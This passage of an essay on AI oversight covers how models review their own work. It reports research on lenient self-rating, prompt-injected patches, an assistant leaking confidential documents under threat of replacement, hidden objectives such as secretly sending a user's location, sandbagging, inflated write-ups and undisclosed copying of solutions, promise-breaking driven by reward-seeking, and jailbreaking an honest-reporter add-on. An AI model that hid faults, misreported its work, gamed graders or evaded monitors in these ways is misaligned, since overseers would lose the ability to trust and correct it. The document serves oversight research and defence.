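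The duty to correct is harder to impose on a model than on a lawyer, because the overseer has to give the model the old critique and the new information, then ask which statements are no longer true. The model should recheck the whole critique. Horowitz found that some FBI agents had verified only the new statements in a renewal, and in one case errors from the first application reappeared in every renewal. The duty can end once nobody is relying on the critique.

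Appointing an opponent takes more effort, so an overseer should save it for decisions that would be hard to reverse or could seriously harm people who have no say in them. The opponent, which could be a person or a model from another developer, should make the best honest case against the work on behalf of those people, in this example the patients. It needs the original records because, with only the critique, it can attack the reasoning but will struggle to discover what is missing. It should work from the records before reading the critique, so that the critique doesn't influence where it looks.

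Opponents can also raise weak objections. In *Brink's Mat*, Lord Justice Slade complained that some defendants alleged non-disclosure on weak grounds because they had little hope of winning otherwise. An opponent that is rewarded for every objection will have a similar incentive. The overseer should require evidence for each objection and let the model answer it, as an English applicant can at the second hearing.

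An important omission is normally a reason to withdraw the approval that relied on the critique. But, as in *Brink's Mat*, the approval can stand if a fresh look at the full record clearly supports it. The hospital might go ahead after learning that the 120 reminders came from an outdated test list. It should not go ahead merely because the agent, when asked, says the cancellations were unimportant.

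## Arrange the review so that the model does not go easy on itself

A model can meet these requirements and still judge its own faults too leniently. Khullar and colleagues found that this leniency depends heavily on where in a conversation the model's work appears, so an overseer who cannot retrain the model can usually still reduce it by changing the layout of the review.

### One action, three conversations

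Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025. In the main tests, a model produced something, such as a patch (a change to a program's code), and then rated it on a ten-point scale. The researchers asked for the rating in three ways:

- **Fresh conversation.** The user presents the patch in a new conversation and does not say who wrote it.
- **Same turn.** The user asks the model to write a patch and rate it in a single reply.
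- **Previous turn.** The patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.

For judgements of correctness, the researchers used real problems from open-source software projects. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be plenty of wrong patches, and ran the official tests to see which patches worked.

To test judgements of security, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like a maintainer's requests for something unsafe, such as a database command an attacker could exploit. Planting instructions in material a model will read is called prompt injection. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so a good reviewer should have objected to all of them.

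Other tests covered computer use. In an office simulation, an AI assistant under threat of replacement could email confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers also used 200 scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails.

When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings correctly ordered 99% of pairs made up of a working patch and a failing one (an AUROC of 0.99). That share fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model rated it in the same turn.

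The AUROC fell because the change of layout raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. An overseer cannot fully correct for this by raising the approval threshold. That would have worked if every rating had risen by one point, because the order would have stayed the same and an overseer who approved patches rated 7 or higher could have required an 8 instead.

The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted instructions. Extreme reversals, like the drop from 9 or 10 to 0 in Claude Opus 4's risk ratings for a leak, were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

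The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about the security of its code and found no consistent effect on the bias.

### Why the position matters more than the name

Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference when Khullar and colleagues presented unsafe patches in a fresh conversation and changed only the stated author. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. Ratings of risk fell much further when the patch appeared as something the model had just done.

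The researchers suggest that an earlier action works like a commitment. Developers train models to behave consistently, and a harsh rating would clash with what the model just did. This would explain why a statement about who wrote the patch has little effect, since it gives the model no earlier behaviour to be consistent with. However, the experiments don't establish this mechanism.

Position also doesn't fully explain the bias. The researchers had models rate one another's patches as well, and the bias was strongest when a model rated its own patch. Models therefore seem to recognise their own work somehow, even when nobody tells them whose it is.

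This bias is easy to miss in testing because developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by people or by other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 in both of the layouts where GPT-5 had scored lower when rating its own patches. A developer who saw that result might choose an approval threshold that fails once the reviewer checks its own work. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewers were different models, so the gap may not come only from self-review. The ratings between many pairs of models are better evidence.

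A test with essays was even more misleading. Seven of the ten models rated essays they had not written as more harmful, on average, when the conversation presented the essays as the model's own. A developer with only that result might conclude that most models are too hard on themselves. Tests on material the model did not produce sometimes reveal that it goes easy on itself, as they did in the 200 computer scenarios, but an overseer cannot rely on them to do so.

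Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not study agents that work for many turns, or long transcripts that software has condensed to fit a model's context. After hours of work, the bias could be stronger because the model has more behaviour to be consistent with, or weaker because the early steps are no longer in its context. The researchers also had few examples of models choosing seriously harmful actions without prompting. Only the correctness test had an objective standard, so a lower risk rating in the other tests shows that the model's assessment changed, but not necessarily that the new rating is wrong.

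### Favouring one's own text

Self-preference is a related but separate problem, in which a model favours text that it wrote, or is told it wrote, over comparable text by others. Self-attribution bias appears when the text stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this to self-preference. A model might also favour its own text without recognising it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) traced the preference to familiarity, as models give higher scores to text that they find predictable. A model's own text is usually predictable to it because it writes by choosing likely continuations.

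Familiarity would also lead a model to favour text that it did not write but that resembled its own. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found such a preference for text by models from the same family. A reviewer from the same family may therefore be too lenient even when it did none of the work.

A model may also prefer its own work because that work is better. A model that answers nine questions in ten correctly should usually prefer its own answers to those of a weaker model. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) accounted for this by using questions with checkable answers. When a model's own answer was wrong, self-preference caused a disproportionate share of its errors as a judge. This is a problem for self-critique, which is meant to find those cases.

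The right precaution depends on why the model favours its own text. Removing the author's name is enough if the model reacts to the label, but not if it recognises the style or finds the text familiar. A reviewer from another model family helps in both of those cases. If the model prefers its own text because that text is better, the overseer should not correct for the preference, but only an independent check of the answers can show that it is better.

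A model may also fail to fix an error because the error is its own. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected errors that came from outside but left identical errors in their own output, which the paper calls the self-correction blind spot. This suggests that moving work into the user's message could help a model find errors as well as judge them more strictly. Song's small study suggests the opposite, so stricter judgement remains the main reason for using a fresh conversation.

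### What the system cards measure

Anthropic often asks Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models, so it tests whether the graders favour Claude. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the test. A small Claude model carried out tasks, and in some of them it did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Other models then scored how safe the behaviour was on a ten-point scale. The researchers told these graders either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another leading model had, and compared the scores.

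Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts attributed to Claude, especially when it was reminded in its instructions that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of the four versions of the test. The effect was below 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was below 0.1 points and too small to distinguish from zero.

The improvement did not last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, reports that this model was the first since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. It scored the same bad behaviour about 0.1 points more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. Anthropic has kept the subject under review. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for the next model has a section on self-serving bias.

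A bias of 0.1 points is small, but this test changes only the stated author, which Khullar and colleagues also found to have little effect. In the Mythos Preview version, the researchers took the transcripts from a model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognise its own work. The result is reassuring about a Claude model that grades another model's transcript in a new conversation, but it is no evidence about a coding agent whose user asks, at the end of a long task, whether the work is safe.

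An average can also hide a few large errors. If a grader moved one transcript in 90 by nine points and left the rest unchanged, the average shift would still be 0.1. An overseer who runs this test should look at the largest individual changes as well as the mean.

### Write-ups that overstate the work

A reviewer often receives the agent's own account of the work along with the work itself, and that account may be too favourable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a training method that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results.

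A model's inflated account of its work can mislead even someone who is looking for cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to take forbidden shortcuts. A grader marked some of the solutions as cheating. The model had described these solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the code did. After skimming the model's explanations, the researcher at first suspected that the grader was faulty. The researcher calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, but anyone could check this discrepancy by comparing the explanation with the code.

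A write-up can also mislead by what it leaves out. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user. The code may work, so a reviewer who reads the write-up and tests the code could find nothing wrong. But a manager deciding whether to trust the agent with a harder problem would want to know that it had copied the answer.

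### Laying out the review

An overseer can protect a review from these biases in several ways, and it makes sense to begin with the cheapest.

The first step is to open a new conversation for the review, which Khullar and colleagues describe as a relatively easy way to avoid the failures they found. A follow-up question in the original conversation takes less computation, because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the text. A new conversation lacks the history of the task, so the overseer has to supply the original instructions, the changed files and the logs. A question in the original conversation can still be a useful extra, particularly if the developer has trained the model to give honest reports, but it should not be the only review.

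The overseer should then paste the patch and the logs into the user's message as documents to examine. A new session does not help much if the software reloads the old messages and labels them as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues did something very similar in their previous-turn test, where they inserted a recorded patch as an assistant message, and the bias was still there.

The stated author makes little difference, so the overseer can leave the author unnamed and need not pretend that someone else did the work. Asking for fairness doesn't help much either. When Khullar and colleagues tried phrases such as "judge this fairly" in the fresh conversation, the ratings hardly changed.

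The reviewer should also not see earlier verdicts until it has reached its own. These include the agent's final report, previous reviews, and comments in the files such as "checked, works fine". A reviewer that can read an earlier review may copy it, as one Claude reviewer has done. Raw test output is evidence rather than a verdict, so the reviewer needs it from the start. Once the reviewer has listed the faults it found in the records, the overseer can show it the agent's final report and ask which statements the records contradict. This order keeps an inflated report from influencing where the reviewer looks.

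In the example of the agent that moved a program to a new server, the reviewer would first receive the engineer's instructions, the code before and after the move, and every log, including the sub-agents' logs. It would see the agent's statement that all tests pass only later. If it found that three payment tests were switched off, it would list that as a fault. A reviewer that read the agent's statement first might accept the agent's reason for switching them off.

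When the decision matters more, the overseer should use a model from another family. Such a model has no earlier action of its own to defend and is less likely to find the text familiar. It will also miss somewhat different faults, although Song's results suggest that the difference is modest. The overseer may lose some inside knowledge, but a capable outside model that read the transcript detected misconduct better than directly questioning the model did. However, the logs may contain customers' data or trade secrets that the overseer may not be allowed to send to another company. If so, a fresh conversation with the same model is still much better than a follow-up question.

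An overseer can test whether the layout affects their own agent's ratings. They need perhaps 50 pieces of the agent's work whose quality they already know from independent tests. The agent rates each piece twice, in separate conversations, once as its own previous message and once as a document from the user. If the bad pieces get better ratings when they appear as the agent's own message, the agent has the bias and the overseer should not rely on follow-up questions. The pieces must be the agent's own work because the bias might not appear with other people's mistakes.

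### Running the review several times

A model's output is partly random, so a critic may notice a fault in one run and miss it in the next. The overseer can therefore run the same review many times, each in its own conversation, and collect everything the critic reports in any of them.

Suppose that a critic names a certain hidden fault in 10% of runs. It misses the fault 90% of the time, so the probability that 20 independent runs all miss it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. The probability that at least one run names it is therefore

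*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88*

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each run has a 2% chance of reporting a fault in a sound piece of work, the chance that at least one of 20 runs will do so is

*1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33*

The table applies these invented rates to 100 records, of which 10 contain a hidden fault and 90 are sound. It also includes a stricter rule, under which the overseer investigates a record only if at least two of the 20 runs flag it.

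| Rule for investigating a record | Chance of flagging a faulty record | Chance of flagging a sound record | Faulty records found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run flags it | 10% | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| At least 1 of 20 runs flags it | 88% | 33% | 9 | 30 |
| At least 2 of 20 runs flag it | 61% | 6% | 6 | 5 |

The best rule depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alarm. For a program that calculates drug doses, finding three more faults may justify 30 false alarms. For appointment reminders, the stricter rule is probably better. A majority vote would be a mistake in either case, because 11 of the 20 runs would almost never agree on a fault that each has only a 10% chance of naming.

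The overseer can also sort the reports by how easy they are to check. If a single run reports that line 212 of a log shows rejected records, someone can check the log in a minute, so the report deserves attention even if 19 other runs didn't mention it. A vague concern about "possible data problems" can wait until other runs point to the same problem.

The 88% figure is probably too optimistic because it assumes the critic has the same 10% chance of finding every fault. Each run involves new random choices, but all runs use the same weights and usually the same instructions. If the model lacks the information that a certain command deletes backups, that gap is present in every run.

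Suppose instead that, on each run, a critic has a 50% chance of finding one fault in every five and no chance of finding the other four. Its average rate is still 10% per run, but 20 runs would find only about 20% of the faults, not 88%, and another 20 would add almost nothing.

False alarms can have a common cause too. If the model misunderstands a programming library, 15 runs may report the same imaginary bug. The overseer should not give their agreement the same weight as agreement among 15 independent reviewers.

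Seeded flaws can show how serious the problem is. If each run has a 10% chance of catching any given flaw and the runs are independent, about 12% of the flaws should escape all 20 runs. If half of them escape, the critic probably has blind spots that more runs cannot fix. A simpler sign of blind spots is that later runs report nothing new while known flaws are still missing from the list.

The overseer should then vary the runs rather than add more like them. One run could look only for lost data and another only for disabled tests, or the runs could read the files in different orders. Some runs should use a model from another family. Five runs on each of two models may find more faults than ten on one, because the second model can find faults that the first would always miss. The overseer can check this with the same seeded flaws before running the larger review.

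## Reward admissions separately from performance

A better layout and repeated runs help much less when the model has found the fault but training has taught it that mentioning faults lowers its reward. In that case, the developer has to change how admitting a fault affects reward. In the 1990s, economists worked out the basic arithmetic for polluters and other offenders who report their own violations.

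### When it pays to report oneself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a model of law enforcement in which the authority catches only some offenders. An offender can stay silent and risk a large penalty, or report itself and pay a smaller one for certain. If it cares only about the average cost, it reports when

*penalty for reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty if caught*

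In the earlier example of random checks, silence is detected 20% of the time. With a penalty of 10 for detected silence, the average penalty for staying silent is 2, so the penalty for reporting must not exceed 2. If the overseer checked only 10% of critiques instead of 40%, the chance of detection would fall to 5% and the limit to 0.5.

The size of the reporting penalty also affects how often parties offend. At exactly 2, the average penalty for an offence is the same as it was before self-reporting existed. At 0.5, offenders have a strong reason to report but less reason to behave well. Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting saves the authority the work of detecting those who come forward. It also spares offenders an uncertain penalty, but this matters less for a model because reinforcement learning mostly responds to average reward.

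The reward has to depend on whether the report is accurate, including when an accurate report contains no faults. If admissions themselves were rewarded, innocent parties would report faults too, and a model would learn to invent them.

### What self-reporting companies did next

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is a scheme of this kind. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* explains that a company that reports its own violation can have some penalties reduced or waived if it commits to policing itself. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that did both went on to comply better with the rules and improved their environmental performance. Regulators took self-reports as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement effort elsewhere.

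An earlier version of the study reached a narrower conclusion. On average, facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with worse records. Companies also chose whether to report, so some of those that did better may have been planning to improve anyway.

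Inspection still mattered. Short studied hundreds of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and concluded that watching companies was more effective than warning them in getting them to keep their promises.

If an overseer checks an agent less because it has started admitting faults freely, the faults it hides are less likely to be detected, and staying silent may again become the agent's better choice. The overseer should relax checks only for an agent that has already done well on independent tests, and should keep some random checks even then.

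### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI has trained models in a way that reduces the cost of an admission to zero. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the method, which works as follows:

1. The model does a task, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A new message asks the model for a confession, a separate report on how well the answer followed its instructions.
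3. The model lists the explicit and implicit requirements that a good answer should have met. It states whether the answer met each one and why, and adds any uncertainties or judgement calls.
4. Another model, the judge, scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the score for the answer.

When admissions are rewarded separately from performance, a model that cheats on a programming test keeps its reward for passing and can earn another by admitting that it cheated. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where offenders can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalty for reporting is zero, so any chance of detection makes reporting worthwhile. But the confession does not discourage cheating, which the developer must prevent by other means.

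Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way for a model to earn the reward for its confessions, even if it might be able to fool the judge of those confessions as well as the grader of its answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with a trick. Training will favour the trick. A false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an honest confession can show exactly how the trick worked, and it earns more on average as long as the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time.

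This argument works best for blatant cheating. If a fault is so well hidden that the judge accepts 99% of denials, confessing would raise the average reward by only 1%, even if the judge accepted every confession. A report of no faults is also about as hard to verify as the answer itself, because the judge has to search the whole answer, so detecting faults still matters but is now the judge's job.

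One experiment tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same weak model judged the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A model that learned the same trick without any reward for honesty would be a useful comparison, since learning a trick might itself make a model better at describing it.

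Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, on tests unlike the training tasks. A separate judge knew which kind of misbehaviour each test was meant to reveal. Even before training, the model's confessions were mostly correct when it had behaved well. Training made the model more likely, when it had misbehaved, to admit failing a requirement rather than say it was unsure. This helps the overseer, but the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

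Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In this test, the model was told that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. An overseer would most want to know that reason, and may also trust a partial admission more than it deserves.

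Confession training mainly helps with faults a model is withholding, and does less for faults the model does not recognise. Models more often failed to confess when they had been confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose, and the fixed format can miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The request for a confession also comes in the same conversation as the work, which can make a model lenient.

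### Teaching a model to admit small mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They built 770 short conversations from 385 school-level questions. The assistant answers correctly in half of them and wrongly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to make mistakes and then admit them.

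The researchers wanted to know whether this habit would spread to more serious matters. In four long tasks, the model's standing instructions gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to organise a day trip for the user while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

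The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective. The trained version admitted it almost every time, and claimed to have one in at most 1% of the runs where it didn't. A series of four questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. When given a harmless cover story to use if questioned, the trained model still revealed just as much in three of the four tasks.

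Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model only to admit wrong answers, without also training it to give them. They also tried hard questions that the model consistently got wrong while apparently believing its answers. Training it to correctly call these answers false did little for its honesty elsewhere. Training it to say what it believed worked much better, even though those statements were wrong. Training a model to admit faults it does not recognise may therefore teach it to repeat the trainer's opinion rather than report its own.

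The tests were easier than many real cases because the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions. A model may be unable to describe an aim that it picked up during training. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that began to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It found that whether the models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour depended on the subject of those examples.

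In Li and colleagues' tests, a model that confessed was also disobeying an instruction to keep a secret. In a separate test, the trained model followed its standing instructions over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers think this weaker obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. The model completed its hidden objectives about as often as it had before training, so the training didn't improve its behavior.

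### A reporter that can be switched off

Confession training and self-report fine-tuning both change the weights that the model uses for ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the honest reporter in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that an engineer can switch on or off. The adapter stays off while the model works. The engineer then switches it on and asks for a review of the answer, ending in a verdict of pass or fail. Software deletes the review before the conversation continues, so the reporter cannot influence the model's later work.

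The training examples came from a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It wrote each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. It wrote the reviews after seeing the answers to both versions. This gave it information that a reader of a single answer would lack, so the reporter could not learn to match the reviews just by imitating such a reader.

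The main test used a version of the model Llama that researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of its grader, such as a liking for answers that give countries' populations in brackets. They had also trained it to deny doing so. Each reviewer saw equal numbers of answers that did and did not exploit such a preference.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers caught | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy |
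|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model without the add-on | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Faulty model with the add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Faulty model with the add-on, off while it reads the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The ordinary Llama is the most useful comparison because it shows how much a reviewer can tell from the answers alone. The add-on did far better, and its written reviews often named the invented preferences, which an outside reader could not have known. It did equally well when the researchers excluded every topic related to this kind of cheating from its training. This is good evidence that the add-on can use knowledge inside the model.

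The last row complicates the explanation. Accuracy fell in that version, even though the reporter works from the internal states the model had when it wrote the answer. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an add-on active throughout may learn to amplify signs of misconduct as it reads. They trained each version only once and reported the best result from several wordings of the request, so small differences mean little.

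The reporter was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues think the model may make up a figure without representing it internally as false, in which case the reporter would have nothing to reveal. Some reviews described the cheating accurately but argued that it was legitimate and gave a passing verdict, so an overseer should read the review as well as the verdict.

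An attacker can also manipulate the reporter. An automated attacker that targeted only the main model never got a false pass in 30 attempts, but one that targeted the reporter got one in about four. Adding the words "I note I am being jailbroken" to the request stopped 50 further attempts on one model and made no difference on another.

### How much separation helps

The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also has a separate role, but it shares all its weights with the assistant. The researchers tested whether the separate role was necessary by giving the assistant the same training and asking it about itself directly. The assistant's mean AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.907 for the observer. General honesty training reached 0.864.

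Training the observer also made the assistant's own answers more accurate. The AUROC for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, almost as high as the observer's 0.899 on the same retrained model. The assistant may have become better at reporting on itself, or its behaviour may have become easier to detect. A capable outside model that read the transcripts improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, so a change in visible behaviour probably explains only part of the gain. For an overseer, it may matter more whether a developer has trained the model to report accurately than whether the report comes from a separate role.

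### Learning what the grader likes to read

A model rewarded for confessing may learn to please the judge instead of telling the truth. It might list many small faults if the judge likes long lists, and leave out a large one that the judge would struggle to verify. As long as the judge can recognise the truth, an honest model and one trying to please the judge will write the same confessions, so we can't tell from good training results which one we have.

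*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell similar motives apart. The researchers trained copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they said the reverse. This contrast matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that its developer wants the same thing.

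The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. They tested an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that did not include safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
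|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and a similar gap appeared when the task tempted it to falsify reports. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style. The grader's influence on these choices generally grew during training, while the balance between users and leadership changed little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average effect of the grader's supposed style preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

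These results show that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it predicts its grader will reward. Confession training also uses reinforcement learning, so its developers need to test for the same problem. The results do not show that released models confess only to please a judge, because the o3 evidence comes from a single training run and none of the tests involved confessions.

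Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is the easiest way to please the judge, and the experiment with the weak judge supports this for faults that are easy to demonstrate. One could also reply that motive matters little if the reports are accurate. Kaplow and Shavell's offenders report out of self-interest, and the authority still learns what they did. But this works only if the authority can detect offences, and an overseer most needs honest reports of faults that nobody else can find.

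A better safeguard is to score reports against what the model does, not how convincing they sound. In the observer's reinforcement learning, the observer predicted how likely the assistant was to behave in a certain way if the prompt changed. The researchers ran the assistant several times to find the actual rate, and scored the prediction by the square of the difference. If the actual rate is 40%, a prediction of 70% has an error of 0.3² = 0.09, and a prediction of 45% has an error of 0.0025. A contrite tone or a long explanation would not improve the score. This works only for behaviour that the developer can rerun and measure. Also, when the observer reasoned before answering, it did no better than an outside model reading the transcript.

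### Keep the admission free after training

Admitting a fault can again put a model at a disadvantage once people start acting on the admission. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Such training rewards a model for hiding its faults as well as for behaving better. For the same reason, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could learn to evade them.

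A developer can still act on an admission. If a model confesses that it passed a test by reading the answer file, the developer can move the file and repair the test without marking down the answer that led to the confession. Likewise, an engineer can fix a fault that an agent reports and rerun the task.

Companies that only use AI models can also penalise honesty by accident. If a company tries two coding agents for a month and keeps the one that reports fewer faults, it may be choosing the agent that leaves more faults unreported. It should compare the agents on faults that independent checks find, and give each agent credit for any of those it had already reported correctly.

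### A test for candour

A developer can adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to confessions by training two copies of the model on documents that give opposite accounts of what the judge of confessions rewards and what the developer wants. Each copy would then confess after the same 100 tasks. In every task, the model had committed a known fault that it could recognise. The invented results below show how the motives would differ.

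| Model's motive | Faults admitted when the judge likes short reports and the developer wants full ones | Faults admitted when the judge likes full reports and the developer wants short ones |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | 80 | 78 |
| Following the developer | 85 | 35 |
| Pleasing the judge | 35 | 85 |

A candid model admits about the same number of faults in both cases. A model that follows its developer would also be useful to that developer, but an outside customer could not rely on it if the developer preferred a short list. The trial should also include tasks without faults, because a model may invent faults if it predicts that the judge likes full reports.

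A small difference between the copies could also mean that the documents failed to change what the model believed. To address this, Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on models they had trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three longer or more complicated kinds of task, it sometimes made the user-pleasing model look as if it favoured the grader. A developer should run the same check with a model it has deliberately trained to please the judge of confessions.

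An overseer who cannot retrain the model can run a simpler test with two sets of tasks in which the agent tends to take the same kinds of shortcut. In one set, the overseer tells the agent that reviewers will receive the log that shows the shortcut. In the other, the overseer tells it that they will not, although the person marking the trial keeps a copy. If the agent admits 40 of 50 shortcuts in the first set and only 15 of 50 in the second, how often it admits them depends on whether it has been told that reviewers will receive the log.

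Equal numbers would be less informative, because a capable model may recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences openly in the prompt, some models inferred that they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted. An overseer can make this less likely by using ordinary tasks and not mentioning honesty until asking for a confession.

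## A worked case: Claude models reviewing the assessments of Claude models

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked one Claude model to check its draft assessment of another before publication, and has printed the result in the system card under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment". This is an unusual form of same-family review because the reviewer criticises the developer's account of a model rather than the model's own work. The reviewer's main job is to notice what that account leaves out.

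### How the review works

The alignment section of a system card reports tests of whether a model deceives people, pursues aims nobody gave it or evades supervision. Anthropic gives a nearly finished draft of this section to another Claude model, which can also read many of the company's internal Slack channels. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic writes that these channels contained the vast majority of its discussion of the assessment. The reviewer can also use sub-agents to investigate particular topics.

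The prompt instructs the reviewer to compare the draft with those discussions and report any material misrepresentation, any important concern the draft excludes and any other important shortcoming. The reviewer need not look for typos. The prompt also lists three things Anthropic does not want to publish: competitively sensitive information, details that could help people misuse the model, and claims it has not substantiated well enough to stand behind. Finally, the reviewer writes a short opinion that follows the same limits so that Anthropic can publish it.

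Anthropic used almost the same prompt for the five cards from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, so those reviews are easy to compare.

### Six reviews, all favourable

Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its contents list no such review. The card for Opus 4.7, published nine days later, included one by Mythos Preview, described in *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026). The table covers that review and the next five, but not the later cards for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

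| Model assessed | Reviewer | What the reviewer flagged | What Anthropic answered or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Some summary points milder than the details; time pressure; open questions; less evidence from internal use | Broadly agreed |
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No specific test for gaming of training; evidence about early stopping not connected; one claim needed checking | Agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of gaming |
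| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mythos Preview | Problems fixed during development left out; some detail withheld as competitively sensitive; no reasons given for some expected regressions | Called the review reasonable but slightly too warm |
| Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview | A pattern of shortcuts around approval not fully covered; more regressions than the prose conveyed; one passage gentler than the internal version | Published a revised review and described two concerns that the reviewer had dropped |
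| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model directs other agents; overconfidence understated; some inconsistencies | Planned new tests; the review mentions revisions |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Two related observations covered only in aggregate; one small result left out; incomplete list of blind spots | Gave a reason for each omission |

No model in the table reviewed its own card, and every reviewer called the draft fair, accurate or honest. The drafts may have been good, or the reviewers may have been too easily satisfied, and the verdicts alone cannot show which. The published sections contain plenty of bad news. In the Fable 5.1 card, for instance, Anthropic reports that the new model behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

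The reviewers' criticisms are more informative than their verdicts. The comments on Opus 4.7 were probably the most awkward for Anthropic. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs that it was being tested, it deceived people more often, and the increase was larger than in earlier models. Mythos Preview wrote that the authors had worked under time pressure and would have liked longer to explain results of this kind. No test of the model could have revealed those constraints on the authors. According to allthings.how, Anthropic broadly agreed.

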